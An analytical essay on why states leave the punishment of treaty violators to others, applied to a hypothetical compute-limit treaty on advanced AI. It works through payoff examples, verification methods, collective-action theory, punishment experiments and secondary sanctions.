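# Second-order free riding: why states leave the punishment of treaty violators to others, and what would make joint punishment credible for an AI treaty

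## States, treaties and free riding

Second-order free riding means wanting a rule enforced and benefiting when others enforce it, but leaving the burden to them. Treaties are especially prone to this problem because they bind states under international law, which has no police force. When one state breaks a treaty, the others have to act themselves, and each may hope that another will. Any treaty limiting the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would face the same problem. The argument about enforcement builds on an older, simpler one about why states break shared rules.

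### Public goods

Economists call a good public when nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* credits Paul Samuelson (1954) with the condition about use and Richard Musgrave (1959) with the condition about exclusion. National defence is the standard example, because an army that protects a city protects every resident, and protecting a newcomer leaves the others no less safe. A grain of rice meets neither condition. Fish in the open sea fall in between, because it is hard to keep boats from fishing there, but a fish that one boat catches is gone for the rest.

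The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes public goods that people provide by pooling resources, as when they volunteer for an army, from those they provide by holding back, as when they limit pollution. Among nations, addressing climate change requires restraint, and so does limiting compute, the specialised chips and the calculations run on them that developers use to train and operate AI systems. The amount of calculation used to train a system is a rough proxy for how dangerous the system might be. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of recent proposals, recommends a treaty with a compute threshold above which AI development would require rigorous oversight.

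Suppose a group of states agree to a flat ceiling on the size of training runs because they fear that nobody could control the systems larger runs would produce. If they are right, an uncontrolled system built in one country would endanger people in every country, and preventing it protects everyone, including people in countries that never signed. That safety is therefore a public good. But a state that exceeds the ceiling keeps most of the benefit for itself, since its own companies, army and intelligence services get a stronger system. A state that trains above the ceiling while enjoying the safety produced by the others' restraint is a first-order free rider, meaning that it benefits from a rule without following it.

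### The prisoner's dilemma

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the temptation. Suppose each state that keeps the limit makes every state, including itself, safer by 3 units but gives up 4 units of AI gains. With only two states, A and B, there are four possible outcomes. Each cell lists A's result first and B's second.

| | B keeps the limit | B exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
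| A exceeds it | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If both keep the limit, each gains 3 from its own restraint and 3 from the other's but loses 4 by holding back, for a net gain of 2. If B keeps the limit, A gets 3 by exceeding it and 2 by keeping it. If B exceeds it, A gets 0 by exceeding it too and −1 by holding back alone. A does better by exceeding the limit whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both exceed it and get 0, though each would have got 2 if both had kept it.

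This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each gains by confessing whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both stayed silent than if both confessed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the usual names for the four payoffs: temptation (here 3), reward (2), punishment (0) and sucker (−1). Any other numbers in the same order would give the same dilemma. In this list, "punishment" means what each player gets when both defect, not a penalty imposed on a violator.

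An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Both states exceeding the limit is an equilibrium, because a state that returned to the limit alone would drop from 0 to −1. If both keep to the limit, either could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by exceeding it, so that is not an equilibrium. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it, and in this one each state gets 0 when both could have had 2. Signing a treaty does not change these payoffs unless breaking a promise harms the state in some further way, for instance by damaging its government's reputation.

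Adding more states makes the problem worse in one respect, because the amount at stake grows while the gain from cheating stays the same. If *m* other states keep the limit, a state gets 3*m* by exceeding it and 3(*m* + 1) − 4, or 3*m* − 1, by keeping it, so it always gains 1 by cheating. With twenty states, each gets 56 if all keep the limit and nothing if all exceed it. David Hume described the effect of group size in the eighteenth century. He wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each knows the whole project will fail if he doesn't do his part. But a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to "lay the whole burden on others".

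All this depends on the payoffs, and governments may see them differently. A government convinced that it could not control a system above the ceiling would not want to build one. In the example, if its own restraint were worth 5 to it instead of 3, it would keep to the limit without being asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about policing. Someone who would gladly avoid paying for an established police service might join a local patrol if there were no police, because one person's help would then matter a good deal. Free riding can therefore threaten a good even when refusing to contribute is not always the best choice.

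Other AI rules may not create a temptation to cheat at all. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) argues that AI raises several kinds of cooperation and coordination problem, and that states should target discrete ones. If states only need to agree on one format for reporting accidents, none of them gains by using a different format afterwards, so there is little need for punishment. A compute limit does create a temptation if governments expect large gains from exceeding it and believe that they could handle the result. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn of a substantial risk of defection, since some parties may see a strategic benefit in breaking an AI agreement. Much of the case for enforcement depends on how many governments would believe that breaking the agreement benefits them, which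 cannot be inferred from a payoff table.

### Treaties without an outside enforcer

Thomas Hobbes's remedy in *Leviathan* (1651) was a sovereign strong enough to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose that an outside authority takes 2 units from any state that exceeds the limit. In the two-state table, if the other state keeps the limit, cheating now yields 1 and keeping the limit yields 2. If the other state cheats, cheating yields −2 and keeping the limit yields −1. Each state now does better by keeping the limit whatever the other does, and any penalty above 1 would have the same effect. Governments control pollution at home in much the same way. They pass laws against it, and a factory owner who would rather leave it to others to keep the air clean faces fines enforced by the police.

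States have no such authority above them. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no force to carry out its judgments. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions or authorise the use of force, but any of its five permanent members can veto such a decision, and two of them, the United States and China, lead the world in AI. The Council also has no army of its own, so it relies on member states to carry out its decisions. Other governments therefore have to impose the penalty of 2 units, which was automatic in the example, at some loss to themselves.

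States can punish a violator in several ways. The simplest is to stop complying themselves, so that if one state trains above the ceiling, the others do too. Between two states, this takes back everything the violator got from the bargain. In a large group, it also hurts the states that complied. In the twenty-state example, if one state cheats, the nineteen that keep the limit still get 53 each, and the cheat gets 57. If all nineteen gave up the limit in protest, everyone would drop to 0. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* makes the general point that contributors in a large group cannot punish free riders by withdrawing without damaging their own interests. The safety that the limit produces is a public good, so no one can withhold it from the violator alone.

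Governments can, however, withhold trade, finance and technology. Trade and financial sanctions shut a violator out of markets, freeze its assets abroad or cut its banks off from foreign payments. They damage its whole economy but may leave its data centres running. Denying it technology targets the violation more directly. States that make advanced chips, or the machines for producing them, can refuse to sell them to the violator, and states with large data centres can refuse to rent it computing time. Unlike safety from a runaway AI system, a chip is a private good, so its owner can decide who gets it. The supply chain for AI chips is also narrow, as Scher and Thiergart note, which makes it easier to monitor.

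The last resort is force, such as sabotaging or bombing a data centre. A tariff makes the violation expensive so that the violator's government changes its mind, whereas an attack that destroys the chips ends the violation, at least for a time, whatever that government thinks. Denying the violator chips puts some pressure on its government and also slows its next training run. Pressure and physical disruption need different tests, because a tariff can fail if the violator thinks the gain is worth the expense, and a chip embargo can fail if the violator already has enough chips.

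### Detecting, agreeing and punishing

People who say an AI treaty would be "unenforceable" may mean any of three things. Other states might not find out about a violation. They might know what a state did but disagree about whether it broke the treaty. Or they might agree that it did and do nothing.

Researchers have studied detection in technical detail. Scher and Thiergart define verification as processes or tools that make one party more confident that another is keeping to the rules, typically by detecting violations, and they set enforcement aside. To verify a ceiling on training runs, a verifier would first have to find the chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Alternatively, new chips could report their location, which the verifier would check by timing their responses to servers around the world. The verifier would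 then have to establish what the chips have been doing. A data centre would keep a register of its work, and the verifier would run part of that work again in a facility that both sides trust. The operator would then try to show that the chip-hours still unaccounted for are too few for a forbidden training run.

Each step has weak points. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, and better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so inspectors may have to watch even fairly small data centres. Scher and Thiergart still judge that verifying many AI agreements is likely feasible, given strong political will and some participation by the states under inspection. They write that inspections could begin at once, but that most of the technical methods need years of development. According to an article in Just Security, no credible mechanism currently exists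 for checking what developers claim about their training runs. This is compatible with Scher and Thiergart's judgement, which is about what governments could build.

Parties may also disagree about whether a violation took place. If the evidence is missing chip-hours, the accused government can say that a register was lost in a hardware failure, or that the suspicious work was a set of small, permitted runs. A state with better evidence may have obtained it by spying and refuse to show it. A government that would rather not act has a motive to judge the evidence weak, because accepting it would raise the question of how to respond. Unless the treaty gives the ruling to a technical body or puts it to a vote, each party judges for itself.

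States can fail to punish a treaty violation even after inspectors have reported it and every government has accepted the report, because each waits for another to act. Better monitoring does not solve this problem of second-order free riding. *Treaty-Following AI*, a study of how AI agents might be made to comply with treaties, lists intrusive monitoring and continued enforcement as separate hurdles for agreements on advanced AI, although the enforcement it mentions there concerns commitments to share AI's benefits. In practice, detection and punishment affect each other. Doubtful evidence gives a reluctant state an excuse not to punish, and a state that expects no punishment has less reason to hide a violation.

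### The position of AI treaties in 2026

The question is urgent because governments have begun to fear AI that improves itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) calls this a tipping point that the world may be approaching. If such a system escaped control, punishment could not repair the damage, so the threat of it would have to deter states from violating the treaty in the first place.

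As of early December 2026, no AI treaty provides penalties for states that break it. The closest to a general AI treaty is the framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. It opened for signature in September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China. Only the European Union had ratified it. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, and at least three must come from Council of Europe member states, so the European Union's ratification does not count towards those three.

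Even in force, the Council of Europe's AI convention would do little to restrain a state that wanted to train a dangerous system. The text (Council of Europe, 2024) excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use, and it does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security. Parties report on what they have done and meet to consult. If two of them disagree about what the convention means or how to apply it, they are to seek a settlement by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose.

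## Why punishing a violator is itself a public good

Even a treaty that set penalties would depend on governments to impose them. Economists and sociologists first studied this problem on a smaller scale, in unions, charities and protest movements, whose members have to find a way to get one another to contribute.

### Who pays for the incentives

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Olson disputed the common assumption that people with a shared interest will act on it. When a union wins a pay rise, workers who never paid dues get it too, and in a large union no one worker's dues make a noticeable difference. Olson's remedy was the selective incentive, a reward only for contributors or a punishment only for non-contributors. The incentive has to be worth more to each person than their share of the cost. Olson concluded that most unions could not survive without some form of compulsory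 membership.

But someone has to supply the incentive. Strikers who shun or threaten a strikebreaker take on trouble and some risk, while the rest of the workforce benefits just as much if the strike holds. Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, wrote that using a selective incentive "provides a public good and is therefore subject to the free-rider problem". Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had made the same point in 1970. Oliver (1993), in *Formal Models of Collective Action*, wrote more bluntly that "somebody has to pay for the selective incentive". The problem's present name appears in the title of Heckathorn (1989), *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*.

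Frohlich and Oppenheimer thought that this made selective incentives unimportant, because people who won't contribute to a shared goal won't contribute to making others do so either. Oliver disagreed, because contributing and punishing can involve different losses. A worker who would lose a month's wages by striking may lose very little by refusing to speak to a strikebreaker. Punishments also take fewer resources as they succeed, since there are fewer people left to punish, while rewards take more. If everyone complies, punishers spend only what the threat itself requires. A state's gains and losses from punishing therefore need to be calculated separately from those of complying. A state that is unwilling to limit its own AI development may still be willing to punish others, and one that gladly keeps the limit may refuse to punish.

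### The five premises

Applied to a treaty, the argument that nobody will punish a violator rests on five premises:

1. Cost: punishing is costly to the state that does it.
2. Sharing: if the punishment works, all the states that wanted the violation stopped gain from it, including those that did nothing.
3. Dispensability: no one state's part is decisive, in the sense that joining improves the chance of success by too little to repay that state's cost.
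4. Impunity: nothing happens to states that do not punish.
5. Choice: each state decides for itself, after the violation, whether to punish.

Suppose a government is deciding, the week after a violation, whether to join in punishing the violator. No earlier commitment binds it, and it can treat the other governments' decisions as beyond its control (the choice premise). It will benefit from whatever the others achieve even if it stays out (sharing). Joining would improve the outcome a little, but the government would lose more than it gained (cost and dispensability). Staying out brings no penalty that might change its decision (impunity). So it stays out, and so does every other government in the same position. The argument also assumes that governments care only about their own gains and losses, which isn't always true.

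This is a problem only if the states would have been better off punishing. Suppose that *N* states want the violation stopped, that stopping it is worth *V* to each, and that each punisher adds *q* to the chance of success and pays *k*. A state that joins gains *qV* for itself. Since every other state gains *qV* from its joining as well, the group gains *NqV*. Second-order free riding arises when

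*qV* < *k* < *NqV*.

Each state would punish out of self-interest if *k* were below *qV*. If *k* were above *NqV*, the burden of a state's joining would exceed the benefit to the whole group, and nobody would have reason to regret it if the state stayed out.

### An example with ten states

Suppose that ten states want to stop an eleventh from training AI systems above an agreed ceiling. Stopping it is worth 10 to each of them. Each state that joins in sanctions adds 0.08 to the chance that the violator gives way, and loses 2 by doing so. A state's own gain from joining is 0.08 × 10, or 0.8, which is less than the 2 it loses. The ten states together gain 8, which is more than that loss. The table shows what one state can expect on average, depending on how many of the others punish.

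| Other states punishing | If it joins | If it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 6.0 | 7.2 |

If all ten states punish, the violator gives way with probability 0.8, and each state nets 8 − 2 = 6. If none punish, each gets 0. Yet however many others punish, a state gains 1.2 by staying out. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, now among the states that kept the treaty. Smaller coalitions are no more stable. Three states punishing together would net 0.4 each, which is more than the 0 they would get if no one punished, but any one of them could get 1.6 by leaving the punishment to the other two.

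Olson expected larger groups to do worse at providing public goods. Oliver objects that a model contains an effect of group size only if the modeler puts one in. The ten-state example has no such effect, because safety from a dangerous system is a public good. A state gains 0.8 from joining, and has the same reason to stay out, however many others benefit.

The assumption that every punisher adds the same 0.08 is more questionable. An embargo on chips may be useless if a single exporter ignores it. Suppose sanctions have no effect unless all ten states join, in which case they work with probability 0.8. A state that expects the other nine to join gets 6 by joining and 0 by staying out, so it joins. If it expects even one of them to stay out, it expects to lose 2 by joining and gain nothing. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and Heckathorn (1996) derives it from the prisoner's dilemma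 by letting later contributions add much more than earlier ones. Governments in this position need to be confident that the others will join, and once they are, they have no temptation to cheat. The whole argument therefore depends on how much each additional state adds to the effect of sanctions, which is a factual question. The answer may differ between an embargo and a tariff, which hurts a little more with each state that joins.

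With *q* constant, the example also shows how far each premise would have to give way before a state would punish.

| Premise | Change that would make a state punish |
|---|---|
| Cost | Punishing costs less than 0.8 |
| Sharing | A punisher gets more than 1.2 that other states do not get |
| Dispensability | The state's part adds more than 0.2 to the chance of success |
| Impunity | A state that stays out loses more than 1.2 |
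| Choice | The states bind themselves beforehand to punish together, so each compares 6 with 0 |

A treaty's drafters have the most control over whether states may decline to punish a violator and whether they face consequences for declining, since both depend on what the treaty requires. The cost of punishing and the difference one state's participation makes depend more on who the violator is and what it buys from which countries.

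### Other reasons for not punishing

A state that fails to punish a violator may be free riding, hoping that others will impose sanctions, or it may oppose the sanctions altogether. Governments' public statements are poor evidence of which is true. A government that condemns sanctions for hurting ordinary people, abstains from the vote, and keeps trading with the violator may be sincere, or it may want the sanctions to pass at other countries' expense. Its behaviour when sanctions would cost it nothing is better evidence, because a sincere opponent would still try to block them.

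Doubt about the violation lowers the expected value of punishing it. If a government in the example thinks there is one chance in five that the eleventh state broke the ceiling, the group's expected gain from its joining falls from 8 to 1.6. That is less than the cost of 2, so the government would be right to stay out even if it cared about the other nine as much as about itself. Above one chance in four, the group would gain from its joining. A government that could ask the inspectors for their data and never does is harder to judge. Its doubt may be honest, but it has let the doubt last because an answer might mean bearing the cost of punishment.

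Some states have no means of punishing a violator. If a country sells the violator nothing and holds none of its money, its participation would not make the punishment more likely to succeed, so the other states lose nothing when it stays out. A country is harder to judge if its companies rent computing time to the violator but its laws give the government no power to stop them. That government cannot act when the violation occurs, but it may have been free riding years earlier if it could have obtained the power then and chose not to.

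Oliver observed that people who have been punished may hit back, which raises the cost of punishing. Suppose one of the ten states depends on the violator for minerals, and the threat of losing them raises its cost from 2 to 9. The group gains only 8 if that state joins the punishment, so the ten are better off overall if it stays out. If the threat raises its cost only to 5, however, the state still fears retaliation, but it is also free riding, because the group would gain more than the state's cost. The other nine states would gain 7.2 between them if it joined, so they could cover its net loss of 4.2 and still come out ahead. But somebody has to pay that compensation, and each of the nine would prefer that the other eight did.

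The volunteer's dilemma, in which one punisher is enough, is the case most easily confused with second-order free riding. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann 1985) describes a game in which a single volunteer can supply a good for everyone, and everyone loses if nobody volunteers. Suppose the values are still 10 and 2, but any one of the ten states can stop the violation for certain. A state that expects nobody else to act gets 8 by acting and 0 by waiting. If it expects another state to act, it gets 10 by waiting. Its best choice therefore depends on what it expects the others to do, whereas in the original example staying out was always better. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not count the game of chicken, which is the two-player volunteer's dilemma, as a free-rider problem.

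The states can still fail to act if they cannot agree on who will do it, because each may then leave it partly to chance. *Let George Do It* notes that there is one equilibrium in which all players behave alike and each volunteers with some probability. For the ten states that probability is about 16 per cent, and there is a 17 per cent chance that nobody acts. With two states, the chance that neither acts is 4 per cent. Sharing the cost can make a larger group more likely to act than a smaller one. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), this can happen when the cost to each volunteer is low enough to begin with and drops steeply as more come forward.

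Suppose two countries each make a component that the violator cannot replace, and both keep selling. This looks like second-order free riding, but it could be a volunteer's dilemma, and an outsider may be unable to tell which until one country publicly rules out an embargo. The other would then impose one itself if this were a volunteer's dilemma, but would keep selling under the numbers in the original example.

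### Private gains from punishing

Scholars of international law have challenged the sharing premise most directly. In *How International Law Works* (2008), Andrew Guzman argued that even selfish states have three reasons to keep their agreements. If a state breaks one, others may stop complying in return, may retaliate, and may be less willing to make agreements with it later. Guzman put most weight on this last reason, reputation, because retaliation also hurts the state that carries it out, and each state has an incentive to leave it to the others when many are involved.

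Thompson (2009), in *The rational enforcement of international law*, calls this the sanctioners' dilemma and accepts that it exists, but argues that Guzman overlooked much of what punishers gain. A state that punishes a violator may become known as a defender of the law. It may also become known as tough, which could discourage others from challenging it. Its government may win support from voters or companies that the violation hurt. These gains go only to states that punish. In the ten-state example, private gains worth more than 1.2 to each state would make all ten punish.

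Thompson also points out that one powerful state may value the rule so highly that it will enforce it alone, as the leading member of what Olson called a privileged group. This is an objection to dispensability, because the benefit is still shared but that state now gains more from doing its part than it loses. In the example, a state would need to value stopping the violation at more than 25, rather than the 10 assumed.

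In Thompson's model, a powerful state decides whether to sanction a violator, and a state representing the rest of the world then supports or opposes it. The powerful state will not act if the sanctions would harm it more than the violation does. Otherwise, its decision depends heavily on how other governments would react, because their opposition would harm it politically. They may suspect the punisher of using the law to justify pursuing its own interests. An international institution can reduce this suspicion by clarifying the rule and establishing what the violator did. Supportive governments can also contribute money and supplies, as they did when the United States led the reversal of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait with the Security Council's backing.

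However, the model has only one potential punisher. The other state chooses whether to approve of the sanctions, not whether to impose its own. The model can therefore explain why a strongly committed state might act, but not how ten similar states would divide the work. The private gains from punishing are less certain to solve that problem, because a government that punishes almost alone may gain a reputation for toughness, but the tenth to join a coalition of ten will hardly stand out. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, doubts that reputation explains as much about compliance as Guzman supposed, and the same doubt applies to the reputation of punishers.

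Private gains can also make a punishment harder to defend. If a government's chip companies would profit from an embargo on a foreign rival, that government has an extra reason to support it. Other governments will notice this and may oppose the embargo as a result.

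## Punishing states that do not punish

Where private gains are too small to bring states into a joint punishment, a penalty for staying out might. This would remove the impunity premise. In the ten-state example, the penalty has to exceed 1.2. If it is 1.5, a state that expects the other nine to punish gets 6.0 by joining and 5.7 by staying out. If it expects nobody else to punish, it loses 1.2 by joining and 1.5 by staying out. It therefore joins regardless of what it expects the others to do. If every government believes the threat, all ten join and no penalty has to be imposed, so the threat takes very few resources.

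### The regress

Somebody would still have to impose the penalty on a state that ignored the threat. Suppose nine states have joined the sanctions and the tenth has not. If a penalty makes the tenth join, the probability that the violator gives way rises by 0.08, which is worth 0.8 to each of the nine and 7.2 to them together. If the penalty costs less than 0.8 to impose, one state might impose it alone. If it costs between 0.8 and 7.2, the nine would be better off with the penalty, but none of them would impose it alone. They then have the same problem punishing the tenth state that the ten had punishing the violator. If it is too late for the tenth state to join, penalising it achieves nothing against this violator, and only the effect on later violations could justify the cost.

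The nine could agree to penalise any of them that failed to penalise the absentee, but some state would also have to impose that penalty. Suppose a state loses *c* and gains *g* by imposing a penalty. If *c* is larger than *g*, the state will impose the penalty only if it would lose more than *c* − *g* by not doing so, and some other state has to impose that loss. If the chain of penalties has an end, however long it is, no state will impose the last penalty, because no other state would penalise it for failing to. States that know this will ignore the threat of the last penalty, so they will not impose the one before it either, and so on back to the penalty for the original violation.

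The regress ends if some state in the chain gains more from imposing the penalty than it loses. It also ends if some penalty takes effect automatically, or if a single rule covers every link in the chain. Most proposed solutions rely on one of these three conditions.

### Models of how the regress could end

In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed that a norm can survive if people also hold a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who let violations pass. He tested this in a computer simulation with 20 agents. An agent that cheats gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. Any agent that sees the cheating can give up 2 points to make the cheater lose 9. Under the metanorm, agents can also give up 2 points to make an agent lose 9 if it saw the cheating and did not punish it. Agents with high scores leave more copies of themselves in the next generation. Axelrod concluded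 that without the metanorm, punishing would die out and cheating would spread. The norm held in all five runs that included the metanorm.

Those runs lasted 100 generations each. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) repeated the simulation 1,000 times for up to a million generations, and the norm usually collapsed. Once cheating is rare, agents cheat only when others are unlikely to see them. Other agents are then just as unlikely to notice a bystander that does nothing, so lenient agents go unpunished and leniency spreads until cheating is worthwhile again. The norm collapsed much sooner when Galan and Izquierdo cut both the penalty on bystanders and the punisher's own loss to a tenth, which they considered more realistic. Raising the gain from cheating from 3 to 10 had the opposite effect, because more cheating gave agents more chances to catch bystanders.

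In Axelrod's model, one number determines both how readily an agent punishes cheats and how readily it punishes bystanders who don't punish them. An agent therefore cannot punish cheats while sparing bystanders, which is the behaviour that causes the regress. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last without this link. Governments can easily do one without the other. A government may embargo a violator and still refuse to penalise an ally that keeps trading with the violator.

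In a 1992 model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study the evolution of culture, players lose their good standing if they cheat or if they fail to punish someone who has lost good standing. The rule therefore also covers players who fail to punish a non-punisher, and so on without limit. Where almost everyone follows the rule, a player who skips a punishment becomes the next target. But the rule would hold any behaviour in place, including one that harmed the whole group, and it does not explain how the first few punishers could survive among people who never punish.

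Private gains from punishing might give those first few a start, but Henrich and Boyd (2001) report that Boyd and Richerson found such gains never spread punishing beyond a modest share of the population. Henrich and Boyd instead explain its spread by conformity. If most people obey a rule, they rarely have to punish violators and even more rarely have to punish someone for not punishing. The burden therefore shrinks at each further level of punishment, and a weak tendency to copy the majority can be enough to sustain it. This reasoning suits rules that people break often enough to maintain the habit of punishing, but not so often that punishing becomes a heavy burden. A large state might break an AI treaty only once, with half the other parties staying out of the sanctions. The rest would then have to penalise five absentees at the same time, without an established habit of punishing.

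Punishment is easier to sustain if it saves the punisher resources. *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2004) describes a group whose members can first contribute to a joint project and then, over many rounds, help whichever member is in need. "Shunners" contribute and help, but refuse to help anyone who did not contribute. Refusing saves them the resources they would have spent on helping, and it does not damage their reputation, because the others know why they refused. A member who helps everyone therefore does worse than a shunner. The threat of being refused help works as long as the help a member can expect over the later rounds is worth more than its contribution.

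In *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, Fowler (2005) objected that the model leaves out players who contribute to the joint project but then help no one, and showed in a simplified version that cooperation breaks down once such players enter. Panchanathan and Boyd themselves found that a few shunners cannot take over a group that already practises mutual aid without linking it to the project. The shunners refuse to help neighbours whom everyone else considers respectable, and soon few will help them. Among states, a government that cut off aid to countries for not joining sanctions might be treated the same way if the others saw no connection between aid and sanctions. The model also applies only to help that is a burden to give, such as subsidised computing time. Most trade benefits both sides, so cutting it off costs the punisher money.

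*Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) presents a model that does not penalize people who fail to punish. People first signal that they are willing to punish, and then do so only if enough others have signalled too. Signalling is enough of a burden that bluffing brings no net gain. If too few people signal, those who did bear only that burden. The burden of punishing also falls as more people join in. In the main version, three punishers each bear a ninth of what one would bear alone, so the total falls to a third.

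In groups of 18, where cooperation produced twice the benefit that the cooperator gave up, punishers could do as well as non-punishers only if they waited for at least three others to join them. They had an advantage only in groups with exactly the required number of punishers, because each was then necessary. In groups with more, any one punisher could have stopped without harming the effort. The model therefore overturns the dispensability premise but leaves impunity in place. In the ten-state example, suppose three states will punish only if all three do. Each gets 0.4 if it punishes and 0 if it does not, so all three punish while the other seven do nothing. A threshold of ten could bring in all ten states, but any state that opposes the sanctions or cannot afford them could then block them.

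Some states that support a punishment may be breaking the rule themselves. Heckathorn found that cooperation in punishing others can be surprisingly robust even where people are reluctant to comply themselves, and concluded that hypocrisy may help collective action to begin and to survive hard times. A government that secretly trains AI systems above the ceiling gives up nothing by supporting inspections and sanctions against its rivals, as long as it does not expect to get caught. Its support still makes the others more likely to comply. But if the rivals find out, they may dismiss the whole system of sanctions as a pretence.

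### Experiments with people

In 1986 Toshio Yamagishi tested whether people would pay for a punishment system. Participants in 48 groups of four could contribute to a joint good and, in some groups, to a fund for fining whoever gave least to that good. People who said they did not trust others gave less to the joint good than trusting people did when there was no fund, but gave more to the fund when there was one. Heckathorn later described a similar pattern. Yamagishi's result suggests that mutual suspicion, which makes governments reluctant to accept limits under a compute treaty, could make them more willing to pay for enforcement.

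In an experiment, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000) left punishment to individuals. Each member of a group of four received 20 units per round and could keep them or put them in a common account. Each unit contributed paid 0.4 to every member, so it cost the giver 0.6 but earned the group 1.6. Members then saw what each had contributed and could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Contributions declined over time without this option, but rose from about 60 to about 90 per cent with it when the same four people stayed together for ten rounds. In a second study, published in 2002, they changed the groups every round so that nobody met the same person twice. More than four-fifths of the 240 participants still punished someone at least once, though they had nothing to gain from it and faced no penalty for abstaining.

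People evidently do punish when the five premises imply that they should not, but they also punish the wrong people. In *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman reanalysed the data from Fehr and Gächter's first study and found that punishment had not raised participants' earnings. Average earnings per round in the fixed groups were 24.48 units without punishment and 23.74 with it. In groups that changed every round, punishment reduced earnings from 22.24 to 18.98. Almost a third of the punishment in the fixed groups fell on the group's highest contributor. In two similar experiments in the United States, at least 70 per cent of such punishment, measured in money, came from people who had been punished in the previous round and, not knowing who had punished them, targeted the likeliest suspects.

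The same researchers then ran an experiment with 128 students at Brown University to see what would happen if people could punish one another for punishing. After every third round, the students saw how much each person had taken from low, average and high contributors, and could pay again to reduce anyone's earnings. Students who had punished anybody lost more at this stage than those who had punished nobody, even though the students could have used it to punish non-punishers. When the students saw only their own group's record, each dollar a student had taken from low contributors brought a loss of about 29 cents, and each dollar taken from high contributors about 86 cents.

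The extra stage therefore discouraged attacks on high contributors, which fell to zero by the last round. It also discouraged useful punishment, since people who lost money for punishing low contributors did less of it afterwards. Cinyabuguma and colleagues found that low contributors were especially likely to impose these losses in retaliation. A state that led sanctions against an AI-treaty violator would have similar reason to fear retaliation from the violator and its allies, which it could avoid by staying out.

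Toko Kiyonari and Pat Barclay found a similar result in three experiments published in 2008. Participants rewarded people who had rewarded cooperators, but they did not reward people who had punished or punish people who had failed to. States might therefore be more willing to support a treaty that compensates those that bear the cost of sanctions than one that penalises those that avoid it.

People will punish non-punishers through a common authority. Arne Traulsen, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski (2012) let participants choose between punishing cheats individually and paying in advance for a shared punisher. Most chose the shared punisher if it also fined those who had not paid for it, even though it cost them money when nobody cheated. In *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game* (2016), Ozono, Jin and colleagues gave one member of each group the power to punish,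 using whatever the others contributed for the purpose. Leaders who punished both non-cooperators and those who did not pay towards punishment got more cooperation and support than other leaders, and earned more themselves. Such a leader would stop the regress, because the leader gains from penalising people who do not pay, but this depends on the group accepting a leader with that power.

Groups can also commit to punishment beforehand. *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (Duell, Mengel and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which participants knew the group's total contribution but could not tell reliably who had contributed. Some participants could commit to punishing the whole group if the total fell short of a target. Contributions and earnings were higher than with no punishment or with individual punishment without prior commitment. No one had to decide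 afterwards whether to punish or whom. However, if the group misses the target, full contributors are punished along with the rest.

Outside the laboratory, there is evidence that some societies condemn those who fail to punish. The Turkana of Kenya have no central authority to call up warriors, and rely on informal punishment by peers to keep men from shirking dangerous raids against other groups. Mathew (2017), in *How the Second-Order Free Rider Problem Is Solved in a Small-Scale Society*, asked Turkana participants to react to imaginary cases. They wanted second-order free riders to be punished, as well as people who punished irresponsibly. The participants only had to voice an opinion, which is easier than acting on it. Still, they differ from the students at Brown, perhaps because the Turkana, unlike strangers in a laboratory, share an understanding of who ought to punish whom.

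Governments differ from both groups. The students played anonymously for about 25 dollars each, with equal means and no way to negotiate. Many kept punishing in the last round, when they could no longer influence anyone's behaviour, which suggests they acted out of anger or a sense of fairness. A government may share its voters' anger, but its finance ministry will still work out what an embargo would cost. Governments also know who has sanctioned them, so they can retaliate more precisely, and they can negotiate how to share the burden before they act. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often states will punish. They are more useful as a warning to drafters who expect governments to penalise non-punishers voluntarily, since even people who pay to punish cheats often leave non-punishers alone.

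### Secondary sanctions

Secondary sanctions are the closest thing states have to a penalty on non-punishers. They penalize third parties that keep dealing with a sanctioned target. The United States uses them far more than any other country, and the dollar makes them effective. A foreign bank generally needs an account at an American bank to make payments in dollars. The US government can threaten to close that account if the bank handles the target's business, even if that business has no connection with the United States. Most banks would lose far more by losing access to dollars than by refusing the target's business.

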